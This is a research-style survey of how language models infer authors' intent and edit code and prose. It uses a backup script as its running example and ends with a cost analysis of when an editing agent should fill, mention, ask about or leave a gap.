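However, `diff` only finds missing text. Suppose an agent replaces the script's copying loop with the `find` command. `diff` will show that the loop is gone. Because the `set -e` line is still there, it won't show that the script no longer stops when a copy fails.

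### Noticing missing content

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder kind of omission in notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202. A language model acting as a judge read the consultation's transcript and assessed each note.

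Fox and colleagues set up the judge in eight ways. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judge rated the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. They also tried asking the judge to look for omissions, polling it eight times and having software rewrite its instructions, but none of these made it useful on a single note.

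The judge improved when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither method could detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note still mentioned it elsewhere. The script rewritten with `find` has the same problem, since `set -e` still makes it look as if a failed copy will stop the script.

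The test conditions may explain part of the weakness. The eight judges had to answer without reasoning first, and the single prompt worked only after Fox and colleagues let the model reason. Still, a Gemini judge that did reason scored at least 95% on additions and alterations but only 55% and 68% on omissions in the two set-ups they tried. Doctors in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they did roughly as well with omissions as with other mistakes.

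For the backup script, this suggests that "What happens if a copy fails?" is a better question to ask an agent than "Is anything missing?", because it gives the agent something definite to check. But somebody has to think of that question, and a script has no transcript to draw it from.

One source of such questions is what people usually include. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector on clinician-written summaries to learn which sentences from a patient's notes clinicians tend to keep. The detector then looked for similar sentences missing from AI-written summaries. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from this detector, compared with 3.3 from a system that relied on a language model throughout. A similar detector trained on backup scripts would probably flag missing retries, even if the author had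 deliberately left them out, because it learns what scripts usually include and not why an author would depart from that.

A model may also propose additions without noticing a real gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 2026 paper, tested models on reviewing lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms. When two answers were missing, the models found them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they proposed about 1.1 additions per list even when nothing was missing. A more capable frontier model found more of the missing answers because it was readier to add, but it also made so many wrong additions that its success rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate, and on one of the two kinds of list it was lower.

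These 2026 results make it likely that current frontier models still find additions more easily than omissions, at least when they answer quickly. This work did not test the strongest models with plenty of time to reason or with tools to run the code.

### Inferring what someone meant

Early tests of whether models understand implicature gave mixed results. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did better than their base models. That same year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues asked models why a story character had broken one of Grice's maxims, and the models generally favoured the literal meaning.

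Newer models do better, but there are still gaps. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise an implicature and whether they revise it when the speaker cancels it. In one of its 271 examples, a person says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf there, then adds that the house is taking up their time, which makes it less likely that they do. Ninety people rated how likely the implied statements were, and the models answered true or false. A model passed the cancellation test if its probability for the implied statement fell after the speaker's addition.

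| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an implicature in an invented dialogue | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Recognise one in a real phone conversation | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Notice a cancellation in a real conversation | 0.92 | 0.84 (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |
| Do both in an invented dialogue | 0.90 | 0.76 (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |
| Do both in a real conversation | 0.72 | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |

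The best models matched people at inferring "not all" from "some", but this may reflect memory more than reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all of these items right even when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues hid the sentence containing "some". The models already assigned high probability to the "not all" statements. Similarly, an agent could correctly judge that a backup script is fail-fast by design only because it expects backup scripts to be fail-fast. It would then give the same answer about a neglected script.

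Models were also better at keeping a belief than at changing it. In the real conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly kept its answer after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but it passed only 32% of the tests in which a remark weakened or strengthened the implicature. The 32% may understate its ability, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated its probabilities from ten answers per question. If it answered "true" all ten times, this measure couldn't show an increase in confidence and might miss a small decrease.

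If the weakness is real, it matters for editing code. An agent that has concluded the bare loop is deliberate needs to revise that conclusion when it reaches the comment "TODO: retry when the disk drops out".

### Interpretation by generating alternatives

A model can interpret a speaker's meaning better if its developers make it consider what else the speaker could have said. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this with manner implicatures, where an unusual phrase suggests an unusual event, as in "Ann got the car to stop". They wrote 15 short scenarios, each with an ordinary and a roundabout phrasing, and asked a model to choose between a typical and an unusual interpretation. With a simple prompt, the model almost always chose the typical interpretation, whichever phrasing it had read.

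They then split the task into steps:

1. For each interpretation, the model suggests phrases that a speaker would normally use.
2. It checks whether any of these is simpler than the phrase the speaker chose. If so, the program rules out that interpretation.
3. It judges which interpretation was more likely before anyone spoke.
4. The program picks the likeliest interpretation that remains.

This raised accuracy on the roundabout phrases from almost zero to about 80%. Accuracy on the ordinary phrases fell from nearly perfect to about 80%, because the method sometimes found a hidden meaning where there was none. An agent making this mistake with code would treat an ordinary loop as a statement about retries. The second step was also sensitive to the wording of its prompt, which Tsvilodub and colleagues had tuned during development. They judged the answers against linguistic theory rather than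 against human readers.

For a wider range of implicatures, they had the model check which of Grice's maxims the speaker seemed to have broken. Suppose you ask Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies only "Alex sang a song." She has given less information than you wanted, perhaps because the performance was dull. The program scores each possible violation by how much more probable the reply makes it:

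```text
plausibility = log [ P(violation | reply) / P(violation) ]
```

If the model gives "too little information" a probability of 0.10 before it is given the reply and 0.30 afterwards, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A violation whose probability doesn't change scores zero. The model then generates explanations for the highest-scoring violation, and the program matches them to the available answers by majority vote.

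The same procedure could suggest reasons for the missing retries, such as a wish to expose disk errors or a lack of time. But it relies on the model's ability to judge how much information is enough, which is hard for some models to learn. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models trained on no more than 100 million tokens could pick the appropriate reply to a question from two options. The models averaged 0.74 at rejecting false replies but only 0.58 at rejecting uninformative ones, where guessing gives 0.50. Judging informativeness is hard for children too. Those aged about six or seven had scored 1.00 and 0.58 on the original version of the test. A larger model, OLMo-1B, reached 0.76 at rejecting uninformative replies.

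### Prompting with pragmatic theory

Telling a model about Grice's theory also helps it understand implied meanings. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of the theory in the prompt and asked the model to reason using it. They tested this on 520 multiple-choice questions from Hu's test materials, covering white lies, indirect requests, irony, broken maxims and metaphor.

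The summary improved every model tested. Phi-4 gained the most, scoring 9.6 percentage points higher than with the better of two ordinary prompts and matching human accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, and GPT-4o exceeded the human average. Naming the theory without summarizing it added about one to three points in larger models. The gains were clearest for irony, but the summary didn't always help smaller models on the questions about broken maxims.

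GPT-4o could outperform people on these questions, so current frontier models can probably handle textbook implicatures well. The results for real conversations are less reassuring, but the work described here doesn't include that test for any model newer than GPT-5.4.

A textbook implicature also has a speaker who meant something by it. An agent looking at a bare artifact first has to decide whether anyone meant anything by it. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which uses language models to detect misinformation, comes closer to this problem by having a model describe what a news story left out and the intent behind the omission. But its prompts assume that the omission was intentional. One example in them is "Deliberately omitting event background", done to keep readers from understanding the whole situation. A model that follows such a prompt will always find a motive, even when the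 reporter just forgot a fact.

### Knowing something and acting on it

A correct inference helps only if the model acts on it. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, a 2026 security study, fourteen recent models wrote programs that look up the internet addresses of websites. Attackers can send such programs forged answers. One defence is to randomise which letters in each query are capitals, then reject any answer that doesn't repeat them exactly. Thirteen of the models described this defence when asked, but none had included it in their programs, and the attack worked against all 42 programs. When the specification included a paragraph asking for the check, the attack worked against only 13 of 38.

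These models omitted something they knew about, apparently without deciding to. So if a model wrote the backup script without retries, the fact that it knows about retries is weak evidence that it rejected them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models working on a task don't mention safety-critical signals that they can otherwise report.

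Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside models for a similar gap between knowing and acting. In each prompt, someone shares a thing they made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the opening, where the sender either is proud of the birdhouse or asks the model to be blunt. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight ways of expressing each wish.

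Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sender's intent from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it replies. Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of phrasings and tested it on messages that used the remaining pair. It classified every message correctly in all six models tested, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, so the probe wasn't just recognising vocabulary. The probe also scored 0.99 on two models that had had no post-training, so they must have learned to represent this intent while learning to predict text.

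The result was weaker when Kwon replaced the openings with facts that only hinted at the sender's wish. A birdhouse might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95, but counting words now gave 0.65, so the wording revealed part of the answer. Messages about the present were also warmer. To separate warmth from intent, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, where it scored 0.63 to 0.83, better than chance but far from perfect.

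The models often ignored the intent in their replies. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it didn't offer unrequested feedback. Three human raters checked 60 replies, and the automatic count agreed with their majority 88% of the time. Three of the six models honoured the wish only 57% to 65% of the time:

| Model | Honours the wish by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
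| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Steering means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. Kwon used the direction that was most useful to a classifier for telling the two intents apart. With this steering, the first three models' replies followed the sender's wish much more often, while the other three models had little room for improvement. Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same strength in two models, and none had as large an effect in either.

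Steering is a crude remedy, though, because it also made the models hold back criticism that people had asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies that gave requested feedback dropped from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon had to search for a layer of the network where steering worked, and in four of the six models chose it using the same messages used to measure the effect. For a second pair of intents, wanting support or wanting help, the probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, but steering worked no better than a random push.

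A plain instruction worked nearly as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen 2.5 3B explicitly what the sender wanted, it complied 93% of the time. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%, apparently because it prompted the model to offer more help. Telling an editing agent to "think about what the author intended" might backfire in the same way.

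### How far Kwon's results reach

Kwon worked alone, testing open models on messages written for the experiment. Every model tested represented the sender's intent, including the largest, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so current frontier models probably do too. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the companies that make frontier models don't usually let them see the activations.

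The low rates of honouring the wish are less likely to carry over to frontier models. Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 32B both honoured it roughly 80% of the time by default, although Mistral 7B did better than either, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Reading a frontier model's replies would be enough to measure this, but Kwon didn't test one. The broader gap between what models know and what they do seems more likely to persist, since the models that left out the security check were recent.

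Kwon's contrast also differs from design intent. The person with the birdhouse is writing to the model and wants a particular kind of reply, whereas the backup script's author was writing for a computer, and the agent has to infer what they wanted the script to do. A model might clearly represent what a user wants from a reply but have no comparable representation of what an author wanted from a script. None of these studies probed a model for one as it read code with a deliberate or accidental omission.

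## What do models do when they edit other people's work?

An editing agent may work out why the backup script's loop is bare and still rewrite it, so its behavior matters as well as its understanding. Most measurements of how models edit come from programming, but some cover prose.

### Repairs that outgrow the bug

In their study of over-editing, Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 Python functions, about ten lines long on average, for example by changing `<` to `<=`. In half of the functions, the smallest repair changed a single token, which here is one name, number or symbol. For each model's repair that passed the function's tests, they calculated the excess like this:

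```text
excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(smallest repair, broken code)
```

The distance *d* between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces the same token and inserts 50 others has changed 51 tokens out of 150, a distance of 0.34, so its excess over the smallest repair is 0.33.

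Zhu and colleagues ran 50 model settings, with many models appearing both with and without time to reason. Each setting got a plain request to fix the function and, separately, the same request with a preservation instruction. These are some of the results with reasoning:

| Model | Functions repaired, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, with preservation instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
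| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.5 repaired most of the functions, but its excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Zhu and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested 20 models, five times each, on the one-line bug that GPT-5.4 answered with 60 new lines. Among the models whose repairs always passed the tests, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer models didn't always insert fewer lines than the ones they replaced.

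A large excess doesn't prove that a repair is bad, so Zhu and colleagues compared their measure with people's judgement. Three experienced programmers looked at 100 pairs of correct repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, their choice matched the measure 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% of the time for faithfulness to the original. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, one reader found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes, and couldn't decide about four.

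The unnecessary changes were rarely cosmetic. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 of the most inflated repairs into overlapping categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the whole task again from scratch, and 35% changed the function's output or side effects. In one case, GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs in a function that logged processor use with one record per line, but also made it write the whole log as a single list. The tests still passed, but another program that read the log line by line would have stopped working.

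### Asking for a smaller edit

Zhu and colleagues tested a preservation instruction by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt "Fix and complete my function". Excess fell in all 50 settings, and the average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions the models repaired also rose, by 2.3 percentage points on average.

About two-thirds of the excess remained, but stricter wording may remove more of it. Qwen3-14B was the only model tested with other instructions. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the usual preservation instruction, 0.035 when asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when allowed to change only three lines. The model still repaired about as many functions as before.

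Giving models time to reason had mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced unnecessary edits in most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs more complicated, with extra branches and nesting. With the preservation instruction, it made Grok 4.3 more faithful and DeepSeek V3.2 less so. Larger size didn't reliably help either. In one family of Qwen coding models, larger versions generally fixed more bugs, but the 32-billion-parameter version had more excess editing than the 14-billion-parameter version (0.127 versus 0.108).

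The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working code, but it counts lines and keeps unnecessary edits separate from unfixed bugs:

```text
precision = changed lines that the fixes needed / all lines changed
recall    = bugs fixed / bugs planted
```

Fixing the spaces in the backup script requires changing one line. An agent that changed that line and added nine others would have 100% recall and 10% precision. The benchmark's full formula also allows a few extra lines per bug if the fix uses them.

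All the models were told to make minimal edits, yet none exceeded 72% precision on the main set of single-line bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but its precision was only 40%. On a set with longer bugs, some of them from real projects, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% precision and GPT-5.5 reached 61%, although GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Opus. On both benchmarks, therefore, GPT-5.5 was a capable editor but changed more than it needed to.

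Without the instruction to edit minimally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, which means much of its restraint had come from the prompt. Models fixed more bugs when they could try again with test results and error messages, as a coding agent would, but their edits didn't become more precise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached about 50% precision.

The two studies differ on what an unnecessary edit usually looks like. In the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, about 67% of the unnecessary edits examined altered code that was already correct, and only 10% added redundant checks. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 64% for added checks comes from the most inflated repairs, so it probably overstates how often models add them in ordinary edits.

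### Code that should have gone

Some edits should make a program shorter. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models remove the code that the intended edit removes. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests and the developer's own fix. On 197 tasks that five leading models had all solved, the models left in 28% to 35% of the code the developer had deleted.

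For more than 92% of the lines the developer deleted, the models edited the same file, and for about 70% they edited the same function or class. But they removed the exact line only about half the time.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model classify what the patches did instead. Of the patches that passed the tests, 29.0% kept the old logic and added a new condition or bypass around it. The researchers call this pattern Guard-and-Go. In its most common form, the new condition handles the reported problem, and all other cases still go through the code that the developer removed.

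Keeping a line that the developer deleted isn't always a mistake, since a problem can have several good fixes. To see how often patches pass the tests while keeping such code, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose 34 tasks in which deletions made up a large part of the developer's fix. They gave each task an extra check, which failed if a patch kept a particular piece of the deleted code. Four newer models passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, but only 41.9% when their patches also had to pass the new check. The drop measures agreement with the developer more than correctness, because nothing in the problem descriptions required removing the code.

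Their other benchmark, CanItDelete, avoids this ambiguity. Its 200 tasks come from real changes that only removed code. In each task, the model gets the whole file and a request to delete something. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79% correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74%. The weakest of the twelve models scored 18%. Incomplete deletion caused about 70% of failures.

Prompting helped much less here than it had with over-editing. Telling five of the models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised all five rates, by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 80.5% of the time, because it often also deleted neighbouring code or added something new.

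### Adding too much and deleting too little

Over-editing and deletion avoidance sound like opposites, but a single repair can show both. An agent might fix the backup script like this:

```bash
case $f in
    *" "*) cp "$f" "$dest" ;;
    *)     cp $f $dest ;;
esac
```

The script now uses a correct copying command if the file name contains a space, and the old, faulty one otherwise. The repair passes any test that uses a name with a space, but the script will still fail on a name containing a tab. The three added lines were unnecessary, and the faulty line should have been removed.

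GPT-5 shows both habits. It had the largest excess of any model in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and it kept about a third of what the developers had deleted in Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison. It still changes existing code. Many of the inflated repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined replaced the original approach with a new one, and about half of the patches in the SWE-bench analysis removed or replaced most of what the developer had removed. Models seem readier to replace code than to delete it without a replacement.

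The tests may encourage models to add code rather than delete it. A new branch for the reported problem leaves behaviour unchanged for every other input, so it is unlikely to break a passing test. Deleting a line is riskier if the model isn't sure what depends on it.

### When developers edit the code themselves

A developer's edits show an agent what the developer wants. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 edits that more than 1,000 developers made to AI-suggested code. Developers tended to either keep a suggestion almost unchanged or get rid of it, and they abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes.

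Liang and colleagues then gave models the AI's original suggestion and a developer's first edit to it, and asked them to predict the finished code. The researchers wrote 15 small problems, based on real ones, to test whether the models understood the edit. Among the leading models, 71% of errors came from undoing the developer's edit and reverting towards the original suggestion. These models also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same. In one problem, the developer had begun to write a comment inside a loop, and DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the loop.

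Fifteen problems are too few to give a reliable rate, and the start of an edit can be hard to interpret. Still, this kind of error is worrying for minimal designs. If a developer deletes a retry loop that an AI has just suggested, that is very good evidence that they don't want it, and a model that restores the loop has ignored that evidence.

Developers also change files while an agent is still working on them. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users made changes in 59% of recorded coding-agent sessions. They tested nine models on a difficult version of this situation, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the important part of the code, a simulated user made a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task and sent the agent a message about it. The agent could finish the task only by undoing or reworking that edit.

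Success fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 85.2% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5 points. Harmless user edits made almost no difference, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. Tan and colleagues examined failed runs on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still in effect at the end.

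Models mostly failed by undoing developers' edits in one study and by keeping them in the other. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Liang and colleagues' models could see a complete earlier version to return to, while Tan and colleagues' agents usually had a message announcing the user's change. But edits without a message also lowered success in all four models that Tan and colleagues tried them on. Models also differ in how they fail. Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17% of its failures and more often replaced it with something also wrong.

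Tan and colleagues designed their tests so that the user's conflicting edit is a mistake and the agent is right to overrule it. But a real user who deletes a retry loop that an agent has just written may have a good reason. An agent that had learned to overrule any edit that conflicted with its plan could easily put the loop back.

### Prose and other documents

Over-editing also happens in grammar correction. Minimal-edit correction fixes mistakes and leaves the author's phrasing alone, while fluency correction allows free rewriting. Tests of minimal-edit correction usually treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error (*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, 2025).

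Language models tend to edit more than they were asked to. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), models given a plain request to correct grammar also swap in synonyms and rephrase clauses that had nothing wrong with them. One suggested reason is that the request gives a goal but doesn't specify which edits are allowed. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes voting on each edit and keeping only those with enough support.

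Larger changes can alter what an author meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars, each with comments from an expert. When the students revised their own essays, they typically changed how often they used each part of speech by less than 5%. Three models, given the same comments and told to make only necessary corrections, cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

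One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed, and dropped the "perhaps". The expert's comments may have encouraged some of the rewriting, since they covered the essays' arguments as well as their wording. But the models' changes to the emotional tone were even larger without the comments.

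Models also flatten an author's style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of the writing. All three models moved each feature in the same direction, whether the prompt asked them to improve the story or just rewrite it. They used fewer contractions, wrote "I" less often, and chose longer and more varied words. An author who repeats a plain word on purpose would lose the repetition.

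Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made these changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. The instruction was better at preventing additions, such as dramatic emphasis, than at keeping what the models tended to remove, such as contractions. A general instruction also did little to correct what models removed in CanItDelete, although the problem there was usually that they removed too little. Prompts may be better at limiting what models add than at controlling what they remove.

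Some kinds of editing have less uniform effects. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no consistent pattern in the features it measured in edited text, although "notably" appeared 27 times as often as in human writing. Its editing prompts included requests to shorten, simplify and paraphrase, which may change a text in different ways. All of van Nuenen's prompts were general requests to improve or rewrite a story.

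Authors may struggle to restore their own style afterwards. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their own style, but the results were still closer to the models' writing than to text people had written without help. Light editing should preserve more of the author's style. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a model weakened traces of the author's native language, but treats the size of this effect as an upper bound because researchers usually use such tools more selectively.

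Models can also damage a document over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested long series of edits to 52 kinds of professional document, including sheet music and descriptions of crystals. After 20 rounds, even the best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few serious, unflagged errors. An unusual gap in a document might therefore survive one careful edit but disappear by the twentieth.

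### Three repairs of the backup script

Most of these studies measure how much a model changed, which parts it changed or whether its code passed the tests. Liang and colleagues did score how well models inferred what a developer wanted, but the models could work from an edit that the developer had just made. None of the studies tests whether a model can tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one. Suppose the backup script's only tests check file names with spaces. Precision would then rate three possible repairs like this:

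| Repair | Precision | What happens when a copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the quotation marks | 100% | The script stops |
| Add the quotation marks and `\|\| true` | 100% | The script carries on and reports success |
| Add the quotation marks and nine lines that retry twice, then stop | 10% | The script tries again before stopping |

The second repair gets full marks although it removes the behaviour that a fail-fast author cares about most. It would also barely change the excess distance, since `|| true` is a tiny part of a 40-line script. The third repair gets a low mark even if the author forgot about retries and would be glad to have them.

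A low mark doesn't show why a model added something. The model may never have considered what the author wanted, or it may have guessed wrongly. It may also have understood that the author wanted a bare loop but added the retries out of habit, much as some models in Kwon's experiments recognised what a sender wanted and then ignored it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used developers' own deletions, which are better evidence of intent because they record what somebody chose to remove. But a model can match those deletions by noticing that code is obsolete, without knowing why the developer wrote it. High scores in Zhu and colleagues' tests are just as ambiguous. Every function there was correct before the researchers damaged it, so a model that always made the smallest possible change would do very well. That model would leave retries out of the backup script whether the author had rejected or forgotten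 them.

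## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

An editing agent may look for every clue and still not know whether the backup script's author left out retries on purpose. Once it has added the quotation marks that fix the spaces, it has four options:

- leave the gap and say nothing
- leave the gap and mention it to the user
- ask the user before deciding
- fill the gap

The best choice depends on how likely the gap is to be deliberate and on how much each mistake would cost.

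### Comparing the four actions

Suppose we measure the harm of each choice in units, using illustrative figures. Filling a deliberate gap does 10 units of harm, because somebody has to find and remove the retry loop, which may already have hidden a failing disk. Leaving an accidental gap does 2 units, because the office goes on losing backups. Asking does 1 unit, because it interrupts the user, but it always gets the right answer. Mentioning the gap does 0.2 units, because the note takes time to read, and it halves the harm of leaving an accidental gap, because half of the users who need retries will act on it.

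If *p* is the probability that the gap is deliberate, the average cost of each action over many similar cases is:

```text
Leave:     2 × (1 − p)
Mention:   0.2 + (1 − p)
Ask:       1
Fill:      10 × p
```

Filling is better than asking if *p* is below 0.1, asking is better than mentioning if *p* is below 0.2 (since 1 < 1.2 − *p*), and mentioning is better than saying nothing if *p* is below 0.8.

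| Probability that the gap is deliberate | Leave | Mention | Ask | Fill | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Fill |
| 0.15 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Ask |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Mention |
| 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 9.40 | Leave |

The earlier example of Bayes' rule started from a probability of 0.30, so an agent with no other evidence should fix the spaces and add a short note. It could write that it left the script to stop at the first failed copy without retrying. If the agent finds the past commit that removed a retry loop, the probability rises to about 0.9 or higher and the note is no longer worth the user's time.

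Mentioning a gap is the best choice in a wide range of cases because a note takes little effort to read and can't break anything. But the script also lacks encryption, email alerts and a progress bar, and twenty notes would add up to a loss of 4 even if the user read them all. The agent should mention only the gaps it has some reason to think matter.

The calculation slightly overstates the case for filling gaps, because it treats filling an accidental gap as having no downside. Someone still has to review and maintain the new lines. If the agent asks first and the user says yes, the user has at least agreed to that work.

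### What moves the thresholds

The next table changes one cost at a time.

| Change | Fill | Ask | Mention | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.10 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Filling a deliberate gap costs 4 | below 0.24 | never | 0.24–0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Filling a deliberate gap costs 50 | below 0.02 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Leaving an accidental gap costs 20 | below 0.10 | 0.10–0.92 | 0.92–0.98 | above 0.98 |
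| Asking costs 0.5 | below 0.05 | 0.05–0.70 | 0.70–0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Asking costs 3 | below 0.11 | never | 0.11–0.80 | above 0.80 |

A mistake does less harm if the user can easily reverse it. An agent might put the retry loop in a separate commit that the user can discard with one command, which could lower the penalty for a wrong addition from 10 to 4. Asking is then never the best option. But this only helps if the user notices the mistake before it does harm. Deleting the loop a year later won't recover records from a disk whose early errors it hid, and in that case a penalty of 50 may be more accurate.

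The agent should usually ask when leaving an accidental gap would do more harm. If the office could lose records it is legally required to keep, that harm might be rated at 20, and the agent should ask unless it is very sure whether the gap is deliberate.

A user who is already chatting with the agent can answer a question in seconds, but if the agent is working overnight, a question may hold up the job until morning. The agent can avoid much of that delay by fixing the spaces first and asking about retries when it delivers the result.

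The range in which asking is best is fragile because the calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. If the user sometimes doesn't, and the agent must then fall back on the next best action, asking is worthwhile under the original losses only if the user can answer at least 92% of the time. An office manager who has never read the script may not be able to answer that often. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If leaving an accidental gap carries a loss of 20, and the gap is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, asking has the lowest expected loss even if the user can answer only half the time.

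### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Two large AI companies have published guidance that bears on this choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, which includes interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. A user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices "but not necessarily fix" them. Pointing out a bug without necessarily fixing it is close to the second of the four actions, although a missing retry loop is not clearly a bug.

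Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also list asking too many questions on simple tasks among the habits that make it annoying. Their advice on unexplained instructions resembles Chesterton's rule. If an airline tells its customer service model not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a plausible business reason, as a new employee would. The airline probably doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. But someone wrote the airline's rule, just as someone built Chesterton's fence, so the advice doesn't directly extend to things that nobody wrote.

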